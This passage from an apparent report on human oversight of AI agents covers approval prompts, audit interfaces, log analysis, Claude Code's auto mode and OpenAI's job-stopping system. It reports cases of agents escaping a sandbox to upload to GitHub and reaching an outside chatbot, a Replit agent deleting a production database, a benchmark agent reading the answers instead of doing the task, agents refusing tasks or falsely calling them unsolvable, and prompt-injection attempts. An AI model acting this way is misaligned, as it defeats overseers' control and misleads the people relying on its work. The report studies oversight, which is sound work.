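People did not always act on what they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

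Eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later. By then, some of its actions may already have taken effect. Someone who does this starts as the agent's run-time overseer and returns as its auditor, usually without noticing the change. Participants found the trace long and repetitive when they came back to it. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

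### Flowchart, citation and specification views

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three summaries of the trace by hand. Each summary linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace was always available beside it.

The flowchart view showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification view showed less of the process. It had a checklist of requirements a correct answer must meet and a list of assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

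Each person used each view for three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a correct result. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| View | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

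The specification view did best, but it led the flowchart by only six judgements on wrong results. Each view also had its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the scores.

Six people accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". The flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not how well the agent carried out each step. A flowchart of the invoice agent's bad run might read "collect invoices, calculate totals, create report, email accountant", which looks reasonable but doesn't show the error in which rows went into the file.

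People took about a third longer with the specification view and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. One participant found the context "very torn apart". But people liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find, because the other views made the agent's answer look equally certain whether or not there were such gaps.

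Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference but first for checking a result. A company that chose its audit tool by asking people which they liked best could easily pick the wrong one.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into one interface and tested it on 12 new people. The interface put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and a click took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Each person judged four results with this interface and four with the original trace, with about five minutes for each result. Half of the results were wrong.

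With the new interface, reviewers found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65, an effect size that corrects for small samples), but their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was correct (g = 0.85).

The published averages also make it possible to work out how many errors people caught.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
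| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they rejected two fewer correct results. The gain in speed applies only to errors people caught, and its 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it could be due to chance. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

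If the confidence effect is real, it would harm audits more than its size suggests. With the original trace, people were much less confident about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones, so an organisation could have caught some of the misses by sending low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both, so this would no longer work.

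The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations to match the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. Any AI-written summary that relies on the agent's account will have the same flaw. A better checklist would separate what the agent reported from what other software had confirmed, and leave the rest for the auditor to check.

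People may also not finish checklists. One participant predicted that they would check only some of the requirements because there were so many. Reviewers in the study often checked the parts that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

The earlier figure of 598 traces assumed that the auditor would recognise every case of the behaviour. If his hit rate is only 13 in 24, he needs to read about 1,100 traces, which would take 92 hours.

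### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 13 of 24 wrong results and their misses are independent, together they will catch 79%. But they will also raise more false alarms. At the original trace's rate of 2 in 24, one reviewer would wrongly flag about 166 of the month's 1,990 good runs, and two would flag about 318 between them. The new interface produced no false alarms, but 24 good results are too few to rule out a true rate of 10%.

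Two reviewers are likely to miss many of the same errors. If most people check the arithmetic and skip the sources, a second reviewer will mostly repeat the first one's work. Research on how people search images has also found that a second reader does not always help. It might work better to have one reviewer check the agent's sources and the other its assumptions, and to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

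### What extra time can fix

An auditor has time for checks that the employee has no chance to make at the prompt, such as opening the spreadsheet, comparing report.csv with the invoices or running the task again. In the third study, many participants had enough time to do the whole task themselves in the browser, and the researchers think this may be why the two interfaces gave similar accuracy. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life. An auditor can do so for a sample of runs if the employer pays for the time.

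Spending longer on the same trace helps less. With the original trace, people spent an average of 271 seconds on errors they caught and 252 on errors they missed. With the new interface, the figures were 230 and 234 seconds, so the reviewers who missed errors had not rushed in either case. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, by contrast, a new test could expose the hidden mistake, and people spent longer on the tasks where they fixed it.

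Even much longer audits can fail when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that auditors with full records did little better than chance at telling corrupted from sound work. Across 104 audits, they scored an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their performance did not clearly improve between 30 and 90 minutes.

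People show hindsight bias even when they have plenty of time. The students in Fischhoff's first experiment spent 20 to 30 minutes on each questionnaire, with only a short passage to read, and still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. An unhurried auditor has the same problem unless someone hides the outcome from them.

Some disagreements are about what the user wanted rather than the agent's work. The aquarium's price varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. Others changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working. An auditor could read the whole trace of such a task without learning whether the answer was right. The auditor also needs a record of what the user asked for and how that changed, or has to ask the user.

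## Run-time oversight in deployed systems

The volunteers in the approval experiments spent minutes on invented tasks. Software developers now supervise agents every day on their own code. The companies that make the agents can count how often people approve, refuse and interrupt.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

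Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms), while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong (a switch).

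That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions is probably a result of auto-approve itself. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, whereas someone on auto-approve can only interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. These users may also be unusual, because the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

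The reasons for interrupting don't look much like safety monitoring either. Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

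Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of vigilance unless we also know how often the agent needed correcting.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and the watchers in Mackworth's experiments missed more signals after half an hour.

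People also seem to be less involved when the work is complicated. Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

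Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading.

They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show this, because nearly all the prompts are for harmless actions. Suppose two employees in the invoice office each refuse 3% of harmless actions. The first also refuses every harmful action, while the second approves them all. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the first employee approves 96.9% of prompts and the second approves 97.0%. A manager could not tell from these rates which employee catches the harmful actions.

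Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently can push back. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does. The contrast between plans and commands is suggestive at best, because a developer may reject a plan over a design preference unrelated to danger.

Planted cases are a much better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

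In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful requests. Harmful requests were common in that experiment, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The difference between the two results is in the direction that research on rare targets would predict.

The employee in the invoice office gets through 50 prompts in twelve minutes. If her hit rate then fell to 5%, she would catch one of the 20 harmful actions that come up every ten working days.

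The testers had less reason to be careful than working developers do, because they would have lost nothing if a file in the test environment had been destroyed. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for them, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Even so, the testers' hit rate was only 13.6%, so working developers could do much better and there would still be a problem.

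### What each kind of approval leaves people to remember

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries (such as which folders the agent may open), 15 prompt users for approval while the agent works, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Products differ in how much they present for approval at once, which affects what the user has to keep in mind.

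Approving each action requires the least judgement from the developer at any one moment but the most memory. According to Wang and colleagues, a request to tidy up a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command or call to another service. To judge the thirtieth, she has to remember the goal, the limits she set and what she allowed in the previous twenty-nine. The report.csv email is dangerous because judging it depends on the same kind of memory.

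When an overseer approves a plan, she makes one decision before the work starts. She must then either remember the plan and compare it with what the agent does, or trust that the agent is following it. If an invoice agent put the wrong rows in a file, its plan would still look fine.

A request to approve a file change usually shows the old and new text side by side, so she needs to remember less about that file, but she still has to know which other files depend on it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated alternative to prompts, lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that developers can review the edits later through version control, which stores earlier versions. A developer who reviews the edits before the code is released is still a run-time overseer, like the employee with her five o'clock batch.

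The fourth kind of approval expands the agent's permissions, typically through a button marked "always allow" or "don't ask again". It saves the most prompts, but the permission outlasts the task, so the overseer has to remember months later that she gave it. Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep, because these clicks only widen what the agent may do. They link an agent's deletion of a production database at Replit in July 2025 to over-broad permissions like these.

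Scope creep appears to be common. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, which is almost the same as allowing anything, since a script can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

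A display could list every standing permission with the date the overseer granted it and the last time the agent used it, so that she doesn't have to remember them. It could also let permissions lapse when a task ends. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow an agent's boundaries as well as widen them.

### The approver's working memory

At each approval prompt, the overseer has to judge the action as an expert would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions. The overseer of a coding agent is also its user, so she usually has her own work to do as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) argues that interfaces neglect these demands, and that companies measure their agents by speed and accuracy while treating oversight as a separate matter.

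Dhanorkar and colleagues studied experienced developers who oversee coding agents. To save effort, the developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program. They had become distant from the code they were supposed to review and found even simple faults hard to fix. They also relied too much on the agent when working slightly outside their expertise, such as in a new programming language.

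Accounts like these can't establish an error rate. But Dissanayake and colleagues tested something very close to the second shortcut, and people in their experiment fixed only 28 of 71 mistakes that the automatic checks had missed. The first shortcut is risky because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. For the same reason, a flowchart misled people reviewing finished tasks.

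The paper's remedies include deliberate friction, interfaces that help people regain situation awareness, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation. Mackworth's laboratory experiments give rotation decent support. Friction is more doubtful because enforced waiting failed in the studies of rare targets. A delay probably has to come with something that makes the approver think.

Overseers most need to remember a system's earlier actions when no single action looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model built for long tasks. In one run, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, whereas earlier models had given up. It then used what it found to upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone approving its commands one at a time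 might have mistaken them for ordinary troubleshooting.

OpenAI concluded that monitoring single actions no longer shows where a long run is heading. It paused access to the model, then added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. This makes the run-time overseer's job somewhat more like the auditor's, because the overseer of a long task also needs some of the history that an auditor reads, but in a form she can take in before the next action.

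### Handing approvals to a classifier

If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, companies might do better to ask them to approve fewer commands and let software screen the rest. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

For most actions other than reading files and editing them inside the project, a language model checks the action against what the user asked for. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

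Auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so having them approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This is a strong argument against routine prompts, at least for reviewers who behave as the testers did.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates among flagged sessions also don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

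In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Without auto mode, such attempts succeeded against the same models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode could add almost nothing to the models' own resistance.

The software also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

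Wang and colleagues had argued that people have to stay involved because of this kind of problem. Requests are imprecise, and a better model cannot recover an intention that the user never expressed. They also noted that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that judges it. Their finding that none of the 21 products automatically checked actions against the user's request soon went out of date, but the point about intentions still holds.

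Anthropic addresses the second problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, along with everything the agent has read. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so neither a planted note nor the agent's arguments can sway it. In the invoice office, it would see the words "summary totals only" and the command that wrote report.csv, but not the supplier's note or the spreadsheet, so it might not detect that the rows were raw. Anthropic acknowledges that this protection sacrifices some information about where things come from.

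If auto mode's error rates carried over to the invoice office, it would block about eight harmless actions a day and 1.7 of the two harmful ones, so about one block in six would be correct. In the earlier calculation, fewer than one in a hundred of the employee's flags were correct, even with a generous hit rate of 80%. With only about ten blocks a day, she could also read each one with its full trace, which would take half an hour at three minutes a trace.

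The overseer might never see the actions that auto mode blocks. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The person who then has to decide has been doing something else, and gets a case in which the agent has already failed several times, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The display would at least need to show what the software blocked and why, and the log should keep every block for the auditor, including those the agent worked around harmlessly.

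Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they pay better attention to the rest. In Yan's experiment, people whose prompts a model had screened were no stricter than people who approved everything. Anthropic says its auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The evidence favours automated screening over prompts that people barely read, but nobody has shown that it beats a rested reviewer who sees ten cases a day with the relevant history beside them.

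### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

An overseer who no longer approves each action needs to be able to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release, including through a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

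The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a model in development within 35 seconds. Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote a program forgot to include a stop function. The delay arises because the servers briefly store the result of their permission check before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

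Whether 35 seconds is a long delay depends on the job. The invoice agent takes an action every 14.4 seconds, so it would take two or three more before it stopped. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. At the invoice agent's pace, they would take about 24,000 actions in total before they stopped.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is a good answer to Bainbridge's question of who will notice when an alarm isn't working. A company may not discover that an ordinary stop button is broken until someone needs it, but people will notice a fault in Control Room because it halts the research. The drawback is that every such fault interrupts safe work.

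Halting a system quickly is only one part of an overseer responding in time, as an incident in September shows. An agent in training exploited a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for another two and a half hours.

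A 35-second halt would have saved nearly all of that time if staff spent it looking for a way to stop the job, but almost none if they spent it working out what the agent was doing. In the second case, OpenAI would need a rule that lets staff pause the job before diagnosing the problem, like the preventive actions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance. Pausing a training job usually does little harm, since staff can restart it if the alarm was false.

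In OpenAI's monitoring system, people mostly answer alarms and rarely watch the agents directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes software that reads the models' step-by-step reasoning and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Even with this much monitoring, a person still has to understand the alarm.

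Finding out why the agent had reached the chatbot was a separate job on a different timescale. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added blocks at two independent layers of its network. Such an investigation depends on records of what the agent sent and which settings let it through, so a halt button doesn't help with it. In an international report on research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and auditability as separate principles for managing agents. They put interruptibility under operation and auditability under design and development. This makes sense because a company has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

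## Audit work in practice

A company with good records still has to find answers in them. The invoice office collects 2,000 traces a month, far more than one auditor can read, and its auditor has no obvious place to start. Teams that test AI models have had this problem for longer and have developed some methods for dealing with it.

### From a log to an answer in seven steps

Until recently, people shared these methods mostly in blog posts and internal reports. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) turned common practice into a procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their worked example comes from testing how well agents can hack.

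The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. The researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test itself before they interpreted the agents' scores on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They also recorded the test conditions, such as which tools the agents had and how long they could run, because a trace is hard to interpret without that information.

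Next they built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, after removing empty and incomplete runs and putting the records in a common format. An auditor of a working agent should be more careful about discarding runs. If a run in the invoice office stopped because the employee refused an email, it may well count as incomplete, and the actions she refused are much more likely to be harmful.

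The third step, which people are often tempted to skip, is to read some transcripts. The agents had scored surprisingly badly, so the researchers looked at low-scoring runs. They found agents that called a key step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed agents that refused using different words.

For the fourth step, the researchers could now replace the vague question of whether to trust the test with the narrower question of whether agents failed tasks because they refused to do them. This step includes listing the signs of refusal, some of them indirect, such as an agent drifting into an unrelated activity.

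In the fifth step, the researchers built a scanner (any automated method for detecting a pattern in a log). Theirs was a language model that read each transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. It had to read the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task anyway. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

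The sixth step is to check the scanner against a person's judgement. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals. (F1 combines the share of real refusals the scanner found with the share of its flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) The exact score is hard to interpret because Dubois and colleagues name two different models as the scanner. At this stage they also noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. The scanner and the researcher had agreed almost perfectly under the earlier definition, which left out these cases.

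Finally, the researchers counted refusals for each model. They could also have rerun the affected tasks or tested whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others. Refusals can badly distort a test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of 6,390 transcripts. In that audit, one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it lacked the skill.

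### What the steps require of an audit tool

A random sample is best when an auditor wants to estimate how often something happens. To find problems, Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing some runs, such as those that hit an error or came close to a limit. They also suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. In the invoice office, the auditor could pull every run that sent an attachment outside the company, plus the ten fastest reconciliations of the month.

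The audit tool should record why each trace is in the auditor's sample. Otherwise the auditor may later treat hand-picked runs as typical and overestimate how often the agent misbehaves.

Search has to cover the results that tools return as well as the agent's own messages. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was being tested.

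Dubois and colleagues suggest that once an auditor has found a suspicious moment, reading about five turns on either side of it can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. In the report.csv case, though, the raw rows may have been copied much earlier, so the tool should also link an attachment to the step that created it.

He also needs somewhere to record the patterns he sees and where they occurred, because a good note can later become a scanner's definition. Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the passages it relied on. To guard against automation bias, they also recommend that the people checking the scanner label transcripts before seeing its verdicts. The sample should include transcripts the scanner did not flag, so that the checkers can find what it misses.

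Almost none of this would be usable in fourteen seconds. But the employee and the auditor could use the same scanner, since it can run while the agent works or on stored logs. The employee would get an alert about one email, while the auditor would get a list of every email the scanner had flagged that month and a sample of those it hadn't.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of their advice comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. They did not test whether following the seven steps helps auditors find more problems.

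### Inspect Scout and Docent

The refusal example uses Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Three of the people behind the seven steps work at Meridian Labs, so the example is not an independent test of the tool.

With Scout, a researcher can filter transcripts into a database, search their messages, and run scanners that match keywords or put a question to a language model. Scout automatically prompts the model for an explanation that cites particular messages. The researcher can label a validation set on screen or in a spreadsheet and see how often the scanner's answers match the labels. Writing a scanner takes a few dozen lines of Python at most, but the invoice auditor would probably still need a programmer's help.

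The research organisation Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour. Mohl and colleagues report that Transluce used it to find unsolvable benchmark problems. Another team used Docent on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks and found a bug that had leaked data to an agent on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

### A benchmark with the answers in its code

Mohl and colleagues used Scout to look for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks. Their clearest case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. One task told the agent to run three scripts and then report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. The agent read the labels in the script that draws the plot and ran none of the three, so it could get the right answer without reproducing anything.

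CORE-Bench also marked some good answers wrong. On one task, an agent failed for answering "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue". The benchmark therefore overestimated some agents' ability and underestimated others'.

An approval prompt would be unlikely to catch the first flaw, because opening a plotting script is normal for an agent. It looks wrong only when someone compares the whole run with what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

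The scanners were much less accurate than the one for refusals. These are their results against human grades, adjusted for how the researchers chose transcripts to grade:

| Flaw | Hit rate, GPT-5.4 | False-alarm rate, GPT-5.4 | Hit rate, Sonnet 4.6 | False-alarm rate, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Answer format unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
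| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Tools broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Many of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's hit rate on broken tools, for example, runs from 42% to 100%.

A refusal is usually visible in the transcript, but a scanner needs information about how a test should work to recognise a flaw in it. The scanners flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, probably because its tasks require agents to seek out information they are not supposed to have. They also flagged missing software packages as a fault in CORE-Bench, where installing the packages is part of the task. The human grades aren't entirely reliable either, because graders could see the scanners' output when they judged these transcripts, which Dubois and colleagues advise against.

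Even a mediocre scanner can save an auditor a lot of reading. Suppose a scanner for the invoice agent had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If ten of the month's 2,000 runs were bad, it would flag seven of them along with about 318 good ones. Reading all 325 would take 27 hours at five minutes each. A random sample of the same size would take as long to read but contain only one or two bad runs on average.

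But the scanner would miss three bad runs, and the auditor may not recognise all seven that it flags. If he recognised them at the rate reviewers did with Magentic-UI's traces, 13 in 24, he would confirm about four.

### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments with reviewers last an hour or two, while an auditor may do the job for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for a three-month lecture period. The course's 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors were auditors because they reviewed the assistant's answers after students had read them.

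The researchers assessed the job using SMART, a model of work design from organisational psychology. The letters stand for five characteristics of good work:

- **Stimulating:** the work is varied and meaningful.
- **Mastery:** people understand their role, and the AI they oversee, and get feedback on how they are doing.
- **Autonomous:** they have some choice about how and when to work.
- **Relational:** they feel connected to colleagues and to the people their work affects.
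- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable and roles don't conflict.

These characteristics affect safety as well as job satisfaction. Sterz and colleagues include self-control and fitting intentions among their conditions for effective oversight, and both are harder to sustain in a job that seems pointless.

The tutors had enough autonomy, and the workload was manageable. But they found the work repetitive and felt cut off from the students. They also didn't know what standard to apply. One tutor realised they had seen something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Another said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

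In week nine, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had said so far, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

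The two most popular additions were the filter and peer sharing. Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose what to review with the filter, which made the work less monotonous. One tutor said peer sharing created "a sense of community". Tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations to one another through private channels, so the feature also brought this practice under control.

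If reviewers pick the conversations they find most interesting, nobody can use their findings to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. An audit tool could assign each reviewer a few random cases and let them choose the rest.

The tutors were still unsure at the end whether their feedback mattered. Their comments had changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left the tutors with little influence over the assistant.

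Faas and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that an interface cannot make up for this or for the lack of an agreed standard. A screen can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody with authority still has to decide how the assistant should behave. In the invoice office, the auditor should be able to see what happened to each of his findings, which requires someone to act on them.

The study covered only eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, but seven rated the work as equally or less relational than before, despite the enthusiasm tutors had expressed for peer sharing. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether tutors noticed more of the assistant's mistakes.

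### Eighty-two answers in twenty minutes

Members of the same group had earlier asked people to do a similar-looking job under time pressure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 41 student answers to each of two exercises. That is just under 15 seconds per answer, about as long as the employee has for each of the invoice agent's actions.

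Someone who checks grades before release is a run-time overseer, because she can still stop a wrong grade from reaching a student. But the work looks like auditing, since she has a stack of finished outputs and can read them in any order.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this frustrating and did not have time to finish. One said the layout had led them to revert to "old habits of grading exams". On reflection, participants preferred to focus on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed.

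All four groups designed interfaces with ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups left out an accept or reject button for each test and had only a button to finish the whole task, because they thought that a decision on every test would draw people back into grading. This is a good argument against giving every overseer an approval prompt for every output, at least when the outputs can wait and be reviewed together.

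However, choosing a subset can introduce bias. One participant felt guilty about taking marks away. Another looked for students the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student", and had a better experience than the rest of the group. If everyone worked this way, the AI's overgenerous grades would go uncorrected.

The tutors had time but could not see what their comments achieved. The graders had too little time to check every mark, though they could correct one directly. Both groups wanted filters and a way to share odd cases with colleagues. A company could reasonably build those features once and use them in both an operator display and an audit tool, particularly where overseers review work in batches. The workshops did not test whether any of the proposed designs helped people catch more grading errors.

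### Tools for the rest of an audit

Finding a problem in a trace is only part of an audit. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and compiled an inventory of 390 audit tools, counting white papers and frameworks as well as software. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit, from discovering harms to advocating change.

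Many of the 390 audit tools were for evaluating AI systems or managing standards. Far fewer were for discovering harms (only 45), communicating results or pressing for changes. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. They also had trouble getting good data that nobody had tampered with.

The inventory ends in September 2023, before most companies had agents to audit, and the interviews covered only North America and Europe. The inventory is therefore a poor guide to the tools auditors can buy now. But the shortage of tools for the later stages matches the tutors' experience three years later. They could easily record a problem but had no way to track what happened to it.

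Better tools would not make up for missing records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists inadequate documentation and ineffective logging among the main organisational obstacles to audits. Developers often see documentation as optional because it takes time and they are working on several projects at once. The paper adds that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors have more credibility but usually have access to less information.

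### What outside assessors can see

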